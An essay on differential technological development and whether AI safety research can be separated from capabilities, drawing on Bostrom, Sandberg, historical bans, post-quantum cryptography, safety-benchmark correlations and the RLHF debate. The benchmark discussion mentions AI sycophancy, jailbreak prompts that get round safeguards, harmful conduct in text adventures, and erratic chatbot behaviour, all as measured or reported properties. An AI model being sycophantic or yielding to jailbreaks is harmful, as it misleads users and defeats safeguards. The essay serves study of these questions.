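# Differential technological development and the objection that AI safety and capabilities are entangled

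## What differential technological development says and what it assumes

Differential technological development is a strategy for science and technology policy in which governments, funders and researchers slow down technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that lower it, so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002), but Nielsen points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that the underlying idea did not originate with him. Anders Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that the first case may have been the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of siege defence to cities under threat.

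In artificial intelligence, the strategy means favouring safety research over capabilities research. Capabilities are what an AI system can do across general tasks such as reasoning, coding and research. Safety research is meant to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. It includes alignment (making a system pursue what its developers or users intend), robustness (keeping its behaviour reliable under unusual or hostile conditions) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside it). Critics raise the entanglement objection, which holds that progress in safety and progress in capabilities cannot be separated, or that nobody can separate them deliberately. If they are right, money spent on making AI safe also leads to more powerful AI, or leads to it sooner.

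### Bostrom's argument of 2002

The argument starts from the weakness of bans. Bostrom reasoned that if a technology is feasible and promises large profits, probably nobody can prevent its development, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. A ban is more likely to work if the technology needs rare materials or large factories. If it needs neither, somebody will eventually violate the ban. That may be tolerable for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could mean extinction if the technology is microscopic robots that copy themselves in the wild.

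On this view, people can influence how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive. Bostrom qualified this by noting that the extent of the influence depends on who "we" are. He therefore recommended holding back dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In 2002 he wrote about the *implementation* of technologies, but by 2019, in a version quoted in the forum summary *Differential technological development*, he was writing about their *development*, which starts earlier, in the laboratory.

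The order in which technologies arrive matters because attack can be easier than defence. In 2002 Bostrom thought a destructive nanobot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so the world would probably be vulnerable from the time the weapon existed until the defence was ready. Developing the defence sooner or the weapon later would shorten that period. For biotechnology, the same reasoning favours working early on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Bostrom considered a development neutral for security if it helps offence and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it, in which case the country's lead over potential enemies counts as a gain.

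The same passage put superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, among the technologies worth having early, although the paper also listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might go extinct. Bostrom argued that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with the other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that the gap between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences would shrink. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first. His main exception was that if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds into computers, early nanotechnology would be useful because it would make uploading much easier.

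The case for haste depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. The case weakens if extra years of preparation reduce the danger, and Bostrom later changed his view on this point.

### If everything will be invented anyway

Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky line of research, scientists often reply that the cut is futile because someone else will do the work. Bostrom observed that almost nobody uses this argument against an increase in funding, although it would apply equally well. One explanation is that researchers want funding. A less cynical one is that a technology may bring a small benefit to the country that invents it and a larger harm to everybody, so a government that expects the harm regardless has a reason to fund the research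 and gain the benefit.

Bostrom nonetheless took the premise behind the futility argument seriously, and called it the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. ("Capability" here means anything that technology enables people to do, not only the abilities of AI systems.) *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) had already stated the conjecture and described the mechanism. A neglected capability eventually arrives by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture could be false because some possible technology is too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or because people never develop one that they could have had.

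Sandberg concedes that, strictly, not everything possible will exist, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and matter are finite. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether a civilisation could get a significant capability if somebody in it wanted to. Sandberg also finds support for the conjecture in the "unilateralist's curse", which affects any act that a single party can carry out for the whole world. Suppose each of twenty well-meaning laboratories could release a harmful technology and has an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging it as harmless. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With a hundred laboratories it is over 99 per cent. The same arithmetic favours protective technologies, because one willing funder can be enough even if all the others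 mistakenly decline.

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, Bostrom wrote, it still matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", and funding and other policies can change those circumstances. But if the conjecture is right, slowing a dangerous technology only delays it, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

### Order of arrival and technology couplings

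Whether that time is desirable depends on two kinds of risk that Bostrom distinguished in the book. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while large arsenals exist. A step risk comes with a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and its size depends mainly on how well people handle the transition. If all other hazards together carry a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, waiting ten years for superintelligence adds about one percentage point of risk. The wait reduces total risk only if it lowers the step risk by more than that.

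Bostrom judged the state risks low by comparison, so his position changed from 2002. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, his account implies that faster computer hardware is probably bad because it brings machine intelligence sooner. He still preferred that superintelligence arrive before advanced nanotechnology. The guide also reports that Kenzi Amodei disagreed with Bostrom and thought the state risks might be larger than he allowed. Something seems to stop civilisations from spreading visibly through space, and a runaway AI is an unlikely cause, since it would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. That leaves other dangers, some of which may come before AI.

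Bostrom saw that a preferred order is of little use if the technologies do not arrive separately. Two technologies are coupled when progress towards one tends to produce the other. The book's main example is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Emulation looked like a possibly safer path to machine intelligence because people would understand its performance better than that of an artificial design, it might inherit human values, and the transition might be slower. But researchers learn how parts of the brain work long before they can copy the whole, and others can use those insights to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without reproducing anybody's mind. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into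 neuromorphic AI" before they achieved even a crude emulation.

A funder who backs the safer technology may therefore get the more dangerous one first. Even if emulation does come first, a world of emulations could still build artificial superintelligence and face a second transition. Bostrom was therefore uncertain about promoting emulation overall. He thought it would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that the second could cancel the gain.

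This is an early form of the entanglement problem, raised by the person who proposed the strategy. The later objection goes further in one respect, because safety and capability may be features of the same system, whereas an emulated brain and a neuromorphic AI are different things and an observer could tell which had arrived.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in a passage that the research group Convergence Analysis quotes, widened Bostrom's idea to "differential intellectual progress", which calls for solving the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety faster than the problems of AI capability. An Alignment Forum entry, *Differential intellectual progress*, argues for starting with safety because an unsafe advanced AI requires only capability, while a safe one also requires a theory of safety.

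### Relative timing across a portfolio

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) took the idea from the literature on human extinction and applied it to innovation policy. The paper, which Sandberg co-wrote, starts from climate change, where support for low-emission technologies had shown that timing can be a policy tool. It considers how technologies in a portfolio change the risks from one another, rather than judging each alone. Sandberg's chapter states the principle: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing."

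Three kinds of technology can reduce the risks of another technology. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture at a coal-fired power station, modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies reduce the damage without changing the risky technology. Sandberg gives the example of seat belts and airbags, though it is debatable whether a seat belt changes the car. Substitute technologies, such as solar power in place of fossil fuels, deliver the same benefit with less risk.

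Most alignment research counts as a safety technology because it changes the AI system. This partly explains why the entanglement objection is raised about AI but hardly ever about vaccines. A vaccine does little to help the maker of a biological weapon, whereas carbon capture makes it easier to keep burning coal, and an AI system that reliably does what its users intend is a better product.

The strategy also requires whoever applies it to be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change when the technology arrives. Sandberg thinks effects are easier to anticipate when the danger lies in a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when adoption is slow enough for people to watch what happens. Anticipation is harder for general-purpose technologies, whose uses are unpredictable and usually mix good with bad. AI is a general-purpose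 technology, so the strategy has to be applied to it when its effects are hard to foresee. Sandberg expects research funding to influence timing most in understudied or tractable fields, especially where a technical core already exists and only needs improvement.

Sandberg and Convergence Analysis both lean towards speeding up protective technologies rather than slowing down dangerous ones, partly because new funding meets less resistance than cuts and bans. This preference is politically sensible, but it leaves the strategy more exposed to the objection. If safety research also advances capabilities, a policy that only funds more of it has no restraints on capabilities that could offset some of the effect.

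Sandbrink and colleagues made more modest claims for the idea as they revised their paper. *Differential technology development* (2022) first appeared in October with the subtitle "A responsible innovation principle for navigating technology risks", and its abstract included the finding that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. By December 2023, the "principle" had become an "innovation governance consideration", one way to generate options that would then need wider scrutiny, and the abstract no longer included the finding about late use. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), published in *Science and Public Policy*, dropped the old name. Throughout the revisions, they judged both of the required abilities to be "sometimes viable".

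### Three claims inside the objection

People who call safety and capabilities entangled may mean any of three things, and each would damage the strategy in a different place.

The steering claim is that nobody can reliably control the order in which technologies arrive, because profit, rivalry between states and the number of developers set the pace. If so, even a perfect list of safe and dangerous technologies would be useless. The natural test is the record of past bans and crash programmes. A further question, which Nielsen has pressed, is whether anyone can draw up such a list.

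The inseparability claim is that safety and capability are the same property, or at least require the same work. A model that understands instructions better is more useful and less likely to do harm by misunderstanding them. Researchers who want to learn how to supervise powerful models also need powerful models to practise on. The test of this claim is whether differential safety progress exists, meaning safety improvements larger than general capability gains alone would bring.

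According to the net-harm claim, safety research provides real protection but does more harm than good because of its capability externalities, which are unintended gains in AI capabilities or in the speed of AI development. Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rate more highly. Developers may also respond with risk compensation, taking more risks because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. Suppose a project reduces the danger from advanced AI by one percentage point but makes advanced AI arrive a year earlier, and other people's work would have reduced the danger by two points in that year. The project has then raised the danger by one point overall, even though its research succeeded.

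These claims share a name, but some of them are in tension with each other. If safety and capability were exactly the same property, faster progress in capabilities would also be faster progress in safety, and there would be no net harm to fear. And anyone who thinks safety researchers have brought advanced AI closer accepts that people can change its timing, so they have to explain why people can do this by accident but not on purpose.

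## What the history of other technologies shows about steering

Differential technological development is pointless if the order in which technologies arrive is fixed. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anybody decides now. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and it ends with a recruitment notice.

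Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Isolated societies converge too. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, currency and a professional army.

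These cases show that an invention tends to follow soon after its prerequisites, so one inventor who abstains changes little. They are much weaker evidence about the order in which two technologies with different prerequisites arrive. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have spared the New World massive pandemics. People also don't always use what they have invented. Drago (2025) points out in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts.

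Drago also calls the determinist position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people held back was never decisive. Barnett and colleagues, for example, admit that human cloning looks like an exception, but reply that it would take decades or centuries to give anybody a competitive advantage. Their narrower conclusion, that attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, is easier to test. Even then, they allow that people may be able to delay the technology or regulate its use. Differential technological development requires only delay, so the practical dispute is about how long a delay can last and who can impose it. Jan Kulveit adds that the determinists ignore the possibility that humanity will become better coordinated.

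### Restraints that failed and restraints that held

In the 1990s the United States government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading because it worried about crime and national security. It classified the technology as a munition, restricted exports and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for the government to read messages. The effort failed within five years. An encryption algorithm is a set of instructions that anybody can copy, and people spread such algorithms across borders over the internet.

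Restraints on blinding lasers were more successful. In 1995 states agreed to a protocol against weapons designed to blind people, and it came into force in 1998. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use in battle. Interest in such weapons has stayed low, according to Sandberg, although weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment may partly circumvent the protocol.

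Governments failed to keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the raw materials, processes and key components. Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than legal restrictions to keep the weapons from spreading. Barnett and colleagues consider this history a failure because many countries built and stockpiled the weapons anyway. It was a failure if the aim was to prevent the technology altogether, but if the aim is to gain time, it matters more that most countries still have no nuclear weapons.

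From these and other cases, Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, and when many regulators, developers or customers have a say. Encryption met all the conditions for failure. There was little demand for blinding lasers. Some states badly wanted nuclear weapons, so restraint there was probably due mostly to the size and visibility of the plants. None of the bans was completely effective. Because Sandberg drew these conditions from the same cases they explain, they are a plausible summary rather than a tested theory.

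Bans also affect open research more than they affect the technology itself, because researchers depend on grants and work in organisations that obey the law. Decades of drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific study of the drugs, while production and use remained widespread. A badly aimed ban can therefore stop research into a dangerous technology without stopping its production.

Nielsen nevertheless thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as a lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition to nuclear power seems to have made certain kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody developed them, even though no law prohibited them. Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar price. If they are right,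 a government that wants to restrain a technology should first make a good substitute cheap.

### Solar power as a case of acceleration

Solar power is the main peaceful example of a government-backed substitute. Its early supporters worried that fossil fuels would run out, and later supporters worried about pollution and the climate. Solar electricity was too expensive at first to compete with coal, so public subsidies and research money sustained the industry while the technology improved.

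The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, a pattern known as Swanson's law. If P₀ is the price when cumulative shipments are Q₀, the price at a larger total Q is roughly P₀ × (Q/Q₀)^−0.32. Ten doublings multiply shipments by 1,024 and reduce the price to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of its original level. Cheaper modules sell better, and higher sales bring the next doubling sooner. If cumulative shipments double every two years, the price halves about every six years. A subsidy that pays for the early doublings can therefore have an effect long after it ends, because it brings the industry to the point where ordinary customers pay for later doublings.

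This is good evidence that public support can make a protective technology arrive sooner. It does not show how many years sooner, because nobody can observe the same industry without the subsidies. The curve also shows only a correlation between volume and price. Sandberg lists many possible causes, including practice on the factory floor, standardisation and better methods. Some of the improvement might have come with time anyway.

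Solar power also had the advantage of replacing fossil fuels without improving them. A better solar panel does not make a coal-fired power station more efficient or more attractive to its owner, so every gain for solar improved its position relative to fossil fuels. Most AI safety research lacks this advantage because it usually changes the risky product itself. Success with solar is therefore weak evidence that the same policy would work for AI.

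A closer parallel is the permissive action link, a coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. Engineers had solved the technical problem, but Sandberg reports that military resentment delayed the locks for many years, and that officers may deliberately have set the codes to a row of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features added late often become useless, so timing matters within a single project as well as between technologies.

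The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are larger examples of funding speeding up a technology. Sandberg estimates that each brought its goal forward by a decade or more, but considers them poor models because national-security arms races drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

Even a government that can change the timing of technologies has to know which ones to favour. It faces David Collingridge's dilemma: a technology is easiest to redirect when it is new, but its effects become clear only after industries and habits have formed around it.

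Experts can misjudge a technology even when they are looking for danger. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors allowed him to publish it as a book. American engineers translated the book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Ufimtsev's censors lacked foresight, but Nielsen argues that more information would not always settle whether a technology makes the world safer. Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against long-range missiles looked purely defensive, but many analysts feared it would make war more likely, because a country that can block retaliation has less to lose by striking first, and its rival may act rashly out of fear. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with superintelligent machines, or help companies and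 governments dominate people. Geoengineering might limit climate change, but Bostrom warned in 2019 against forms that would let an individual alter the climate alone, and the climate scientist Alan Robock has identified a risk that it would disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often say the answer to such questions is obvious but disagree about what it is.

In each of these examples, the effect depends on who controls the technology and how others react, and no one can learn either by inspecting the design. Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is defined well enough to be a useful category for long-run decisions. He recommends that independent evaluators keep reassessing any project presented as an example of it.

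Sandberg replies that judgement can be unreliable without being worthless. Solar power is fairly obviously good on balance, and a new, long-lasting environmental poison is fairly obviously bad. Before anybody built nuclear weapons, physicists could foresee that they would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg also thinks people disagree less about what makes a technology safer than about whether the technology is good.

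The reply shows that people can sometimes tell protective projects from dangerous ones, but its examples are easy, and funders need most help with cases like the missile shield. The unilateralist's curse makes those cases riskier. Any project needs only one willing funder, so a dangerous one can go ahead if a single funder mistakes it for protective.

Under Sandberg's conditions for success, the protective technology should act directly on the problem, by a mechanism simple enough to have few side effects. People should be able to judge the result by criteria that hardly anybody disputes. Research policy must be able to speed the technology up, and the technology must be able to spread to wherever the danger is without creating a serious danger of its own.

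### Post-quantum encryption

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets these conditions unusually well, and Sandberg calls it a clear example of the strategy. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that now protects messages and proves identities. No such machine exists yet, but Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that officials want protection early because somebody could collect encrypted data today and decrypt it a decade from now, when it may still do damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began selecting replacements in 2016 and released three standards in August 2024, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Work on these replacements does little to help anybody build a quantum computer.

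In 2026, researchers used AI models to test the new protection. One target was HAWK, a candidate for an additional digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that effectively halved its key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version intended as a target for attackers, the expected effort to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

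HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day. They judged that the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST lists it as withdrawn. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user had to replace it. If the work on replacements had started only once quantum computers existed, the same discovery could have been an emergency.

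A second set of results, on 30 November, concerned standards that NIST had already issued. An internal Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA rest on lattices. As one dimension of the problem, n, increases, the algorithm's running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The two standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength in another way. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions by this method. The panel expects the attack to improve, but recommends continuing the transition to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It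 also wants more standards built on different mathematics, and systems that let their owners replace a broken scheme quickly. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch.

The day before, American agencies had warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption already in use, though these posed no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to Anthropic's lattice papers. But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the discovery was separate and concerned other algorithms. The British agency would not say whether the threat involved quantum computers. If it does not, old encryption may fail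 sooner than planners expected, and in a different way.

The replacements therefore exist before the quantum computers, but they will protect people only if they are in use when those computers arrive, and much of the world has yet to install them. Otto reports that the US government has brought its own deadline for the switch forward from 2035 to 2030.

### The same conditions applied to AI

The most advanced AI models, like nuclear weapons, depend on technology that is hard to obtain, which favours restraint. They need specialised chips, and ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing those chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were in force in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to do it.

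A trained model, however, is a file, and people can copy it as easily as they copied encryption software in the 1990s. Nielsen also observes that small teams can often outdo a leading AI system within a few years. Controls on chips may delay the most advanced systems without keeping any given level of ability scarce for long.

AI does badly on Sandberg's other two conditions for a ban, because demand is enormous and many companies and governments make their own decisions about the technology. Nuclear weapons also attracted strong demand, but only from states, whereas AI developers can sell to almost any business or household. Sandberg therefore considers making AI safe more plausible than relinquishing it.

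Speeding up protection is more promising, though less straightforward than it was for encryption. Alignment acts directly on the danger, as Sandberg's conditions require. But cryptographers can state a cipher's strength as the number of operations needed to break it, and nobody has an equally accepted measure of whether an advanced AI system is safe. AI's general usefulness also makes it harder to separate protection from threat. The ability that exposed HAWK's weakness before anybody relied on the scheme could also expose a flaw in a system that millions of people use, and the effect would then depend on whether a defender or an attacker found it first.

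Drago would rather copy the solar strategy and develop a substitute for full automation, namely AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues answer that such tools cannot compete in the long run, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. Drago accepts that the opportunity may be temporary, because the market for tools that assist workers depends on workers having money to spend. Solar power had decades of subsidy to become competitive, and AI that assists workers might have much less time.

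## What tests on AI models show about separating safety from capability

The inseparability claim is easier to test than claims about history, because researchers can score AI models separately on safety and capability and see whether the scores have to rise together.

### Scoring safety and capability together

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed that anyone who claims to have made AI safer should report the change in both their safety measure, such as resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and general capability. As stand-ins for general capability, they suggested measures such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A method counts as a safety improvement only if safety rises by more than the gain in capability would predict. They recommended that cautious researchers meet a stricter standard by leaving general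 capability almost unchanged.

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that each extra point of capability among ordinary models comes with half a point of safety, and that a team starts from a model scoring 60 on capability and 50 on safety. One method produces model X, which scores 80 on capability and 60 on safety, and another produces model Y, which scores 61 and 56. The differential gain is ΔS − 0.5ΔC, where ΔS is the change in safety and ΔC is the change in capability. This is 10 − 10 = 0 for X and 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 for Y, so only Y is differential safety progress, even though X has the higher safety score.

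Hendrycks and Mazeika's real example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a model saw in training. Ordinary image models detect anomalies better as they become more accurate, but some methods improve detection with hardly any change in accuracy. If the ordinary trend continued all the way to perfect accuracy, a model would still rank an unusual image as stranger than a normal one only about 88 per cent of the time.

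That result refutes the claim that safety and capability are always the same thing, but it covers only one narrow property. Some researchers object that they can't study long-term dangers without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will build them anyway. This reply is weaker for dangers that appear only in very capable systems, because safety researchers who wait for others to build those systems have less time to study the dangers.

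The test also doesn't measure what companies do with a model, so a method could leave every capability score unchanged and still make AI easier to sell.

### How safety benchmarks track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far existing safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything other than capability. They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

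They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If Bᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is the sum of Bᵢⱼwⱼ over all benchmarks. This score accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored −7.56, while the far larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

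Finally, the team reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent, and the team treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

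| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
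| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

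A benchmark's subject does not reliably predict where it falls in the table. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but more capable models do better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises what is right, and no better on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether it acts accordingly. For calibration, the result depends even more on the choice of measure. The Brier score, a common measure of the error in a model's stated probabilities, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for RMS calibration error on the same questions.

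A model's Brier score depends on its accuracy as well as its calibration. If a model is right a fraction a of the time when it states confidence c, its score is the average of (a − c)² plus the average of a(1 − a). Only the first term measures calibration. A model that claims 60 per cent confidence and is right 60 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, so its first term is zero, and its second is 0.24. A model that claims 90 per cent and is right 90 per cent of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its second term is only 0.09, so it gets a better (lower) score.

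Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Critics can point out that around half of the benchmarks, including both tests of alignment with human preferences, largely measured capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the higher scores as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Defenders can point to the other half, since no safety benchmark could have a near-zero correlation with capability if the two were one property. The negative correlations are also a reason not to wait for safety to improve with capability, although the one for weapons is negative almost by definition, because that benchmark is a knowledge test with the scores reversed.

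None of the correlations shows that capability causes safety, because the models came from different developers and differed in size, data and safety training. A rich developer may spend more on both computing power and safety training, and the two scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. A high correlation also does not rule out separate progress, because a training method may still raise a model's safety score without changing its capability. Work on a problem may have capability externalities even if the correlation is low. With only 26 models, the estimates are also imprecise. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 33 per cent would be compatible with a true value from about −7 to 64 per cent. Ren and colleagues advise repeating the measurements as training methods change, and their models are now more than two years old.

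The tests did not cover interpretability, which had no established benchmarks, so the debate about it still relies on examples. Some people expect tools for seeing inside a model to speed up capabilities research, as debugging tools speed up programming. Sceptics ask which major advance came from such tools. The usual answer is Hyena, a design meant to let models handle much longer texts. Its developers cited interpretability research, but that is weak evidence that the research was decisive.

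### RLHF and InstructGPT

A more direct test is to change how one model is trained and compare it with the original. OpenAI did this in the experiment that critics of safety research cite most. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next piece of text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

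Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT about 85 per cent of the time. InstructGPT also did better on some safety measures. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. They produced about 25 per cent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more when asked to be toxic, and they were no less biased. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size.

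Scores fell on several standard language benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to use unaligned models. Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training made the drops smaller on every benchmark and raised one score above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation scores remained below GPT-3's.

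On these figures InstructGPT passes the safety-capabilities test, since truthfulness mostly rose while general benchmark scores fell or stayed about level. Yet the final training helped OpenAI's customers as much as making the model more than a hundred times larger, and it took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3. The same year, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave this kind of training as an example of a safety goal that advances capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a capability. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if a user worded the request carefully, so much of what RLHF added was ease of use, which made the model much easier to sell without greatly extending what it could do.

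Critics focus on the commercial gain from RLHF. OpenAI also used it in ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022 and by one estimate had 100 million monthly users within two months. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, defended the research in a post two months after the release. A critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities.

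Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that researchers can hardly study the harder problems of alignment until they have built the basic solution, RLHF, and watched it fail. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. Christiano also thought RLHF had a small commercial effect, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. On this view, holding RLHF back would have let people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. Christiano's "wild guess" was that work on RLHF brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

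Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF, and the evidence on that is poor. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI released in 2022, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. Defenders reported a real but modest difference between them, and credited ChatGPT's success to its free, simple chat interface. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose behaviour in early 2023 seemed too erratic for a commercial product. If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, then RLHF mattered a great deal, but the claim about Sydney's training was an outsider's guess.

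Another commenter said this defence also weakens the case for the early work, because if others would soon have invented RLHF anyway, the work did little good as well as little harm. The answer was that doing something sooner, and in a different way, can still matter. That is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

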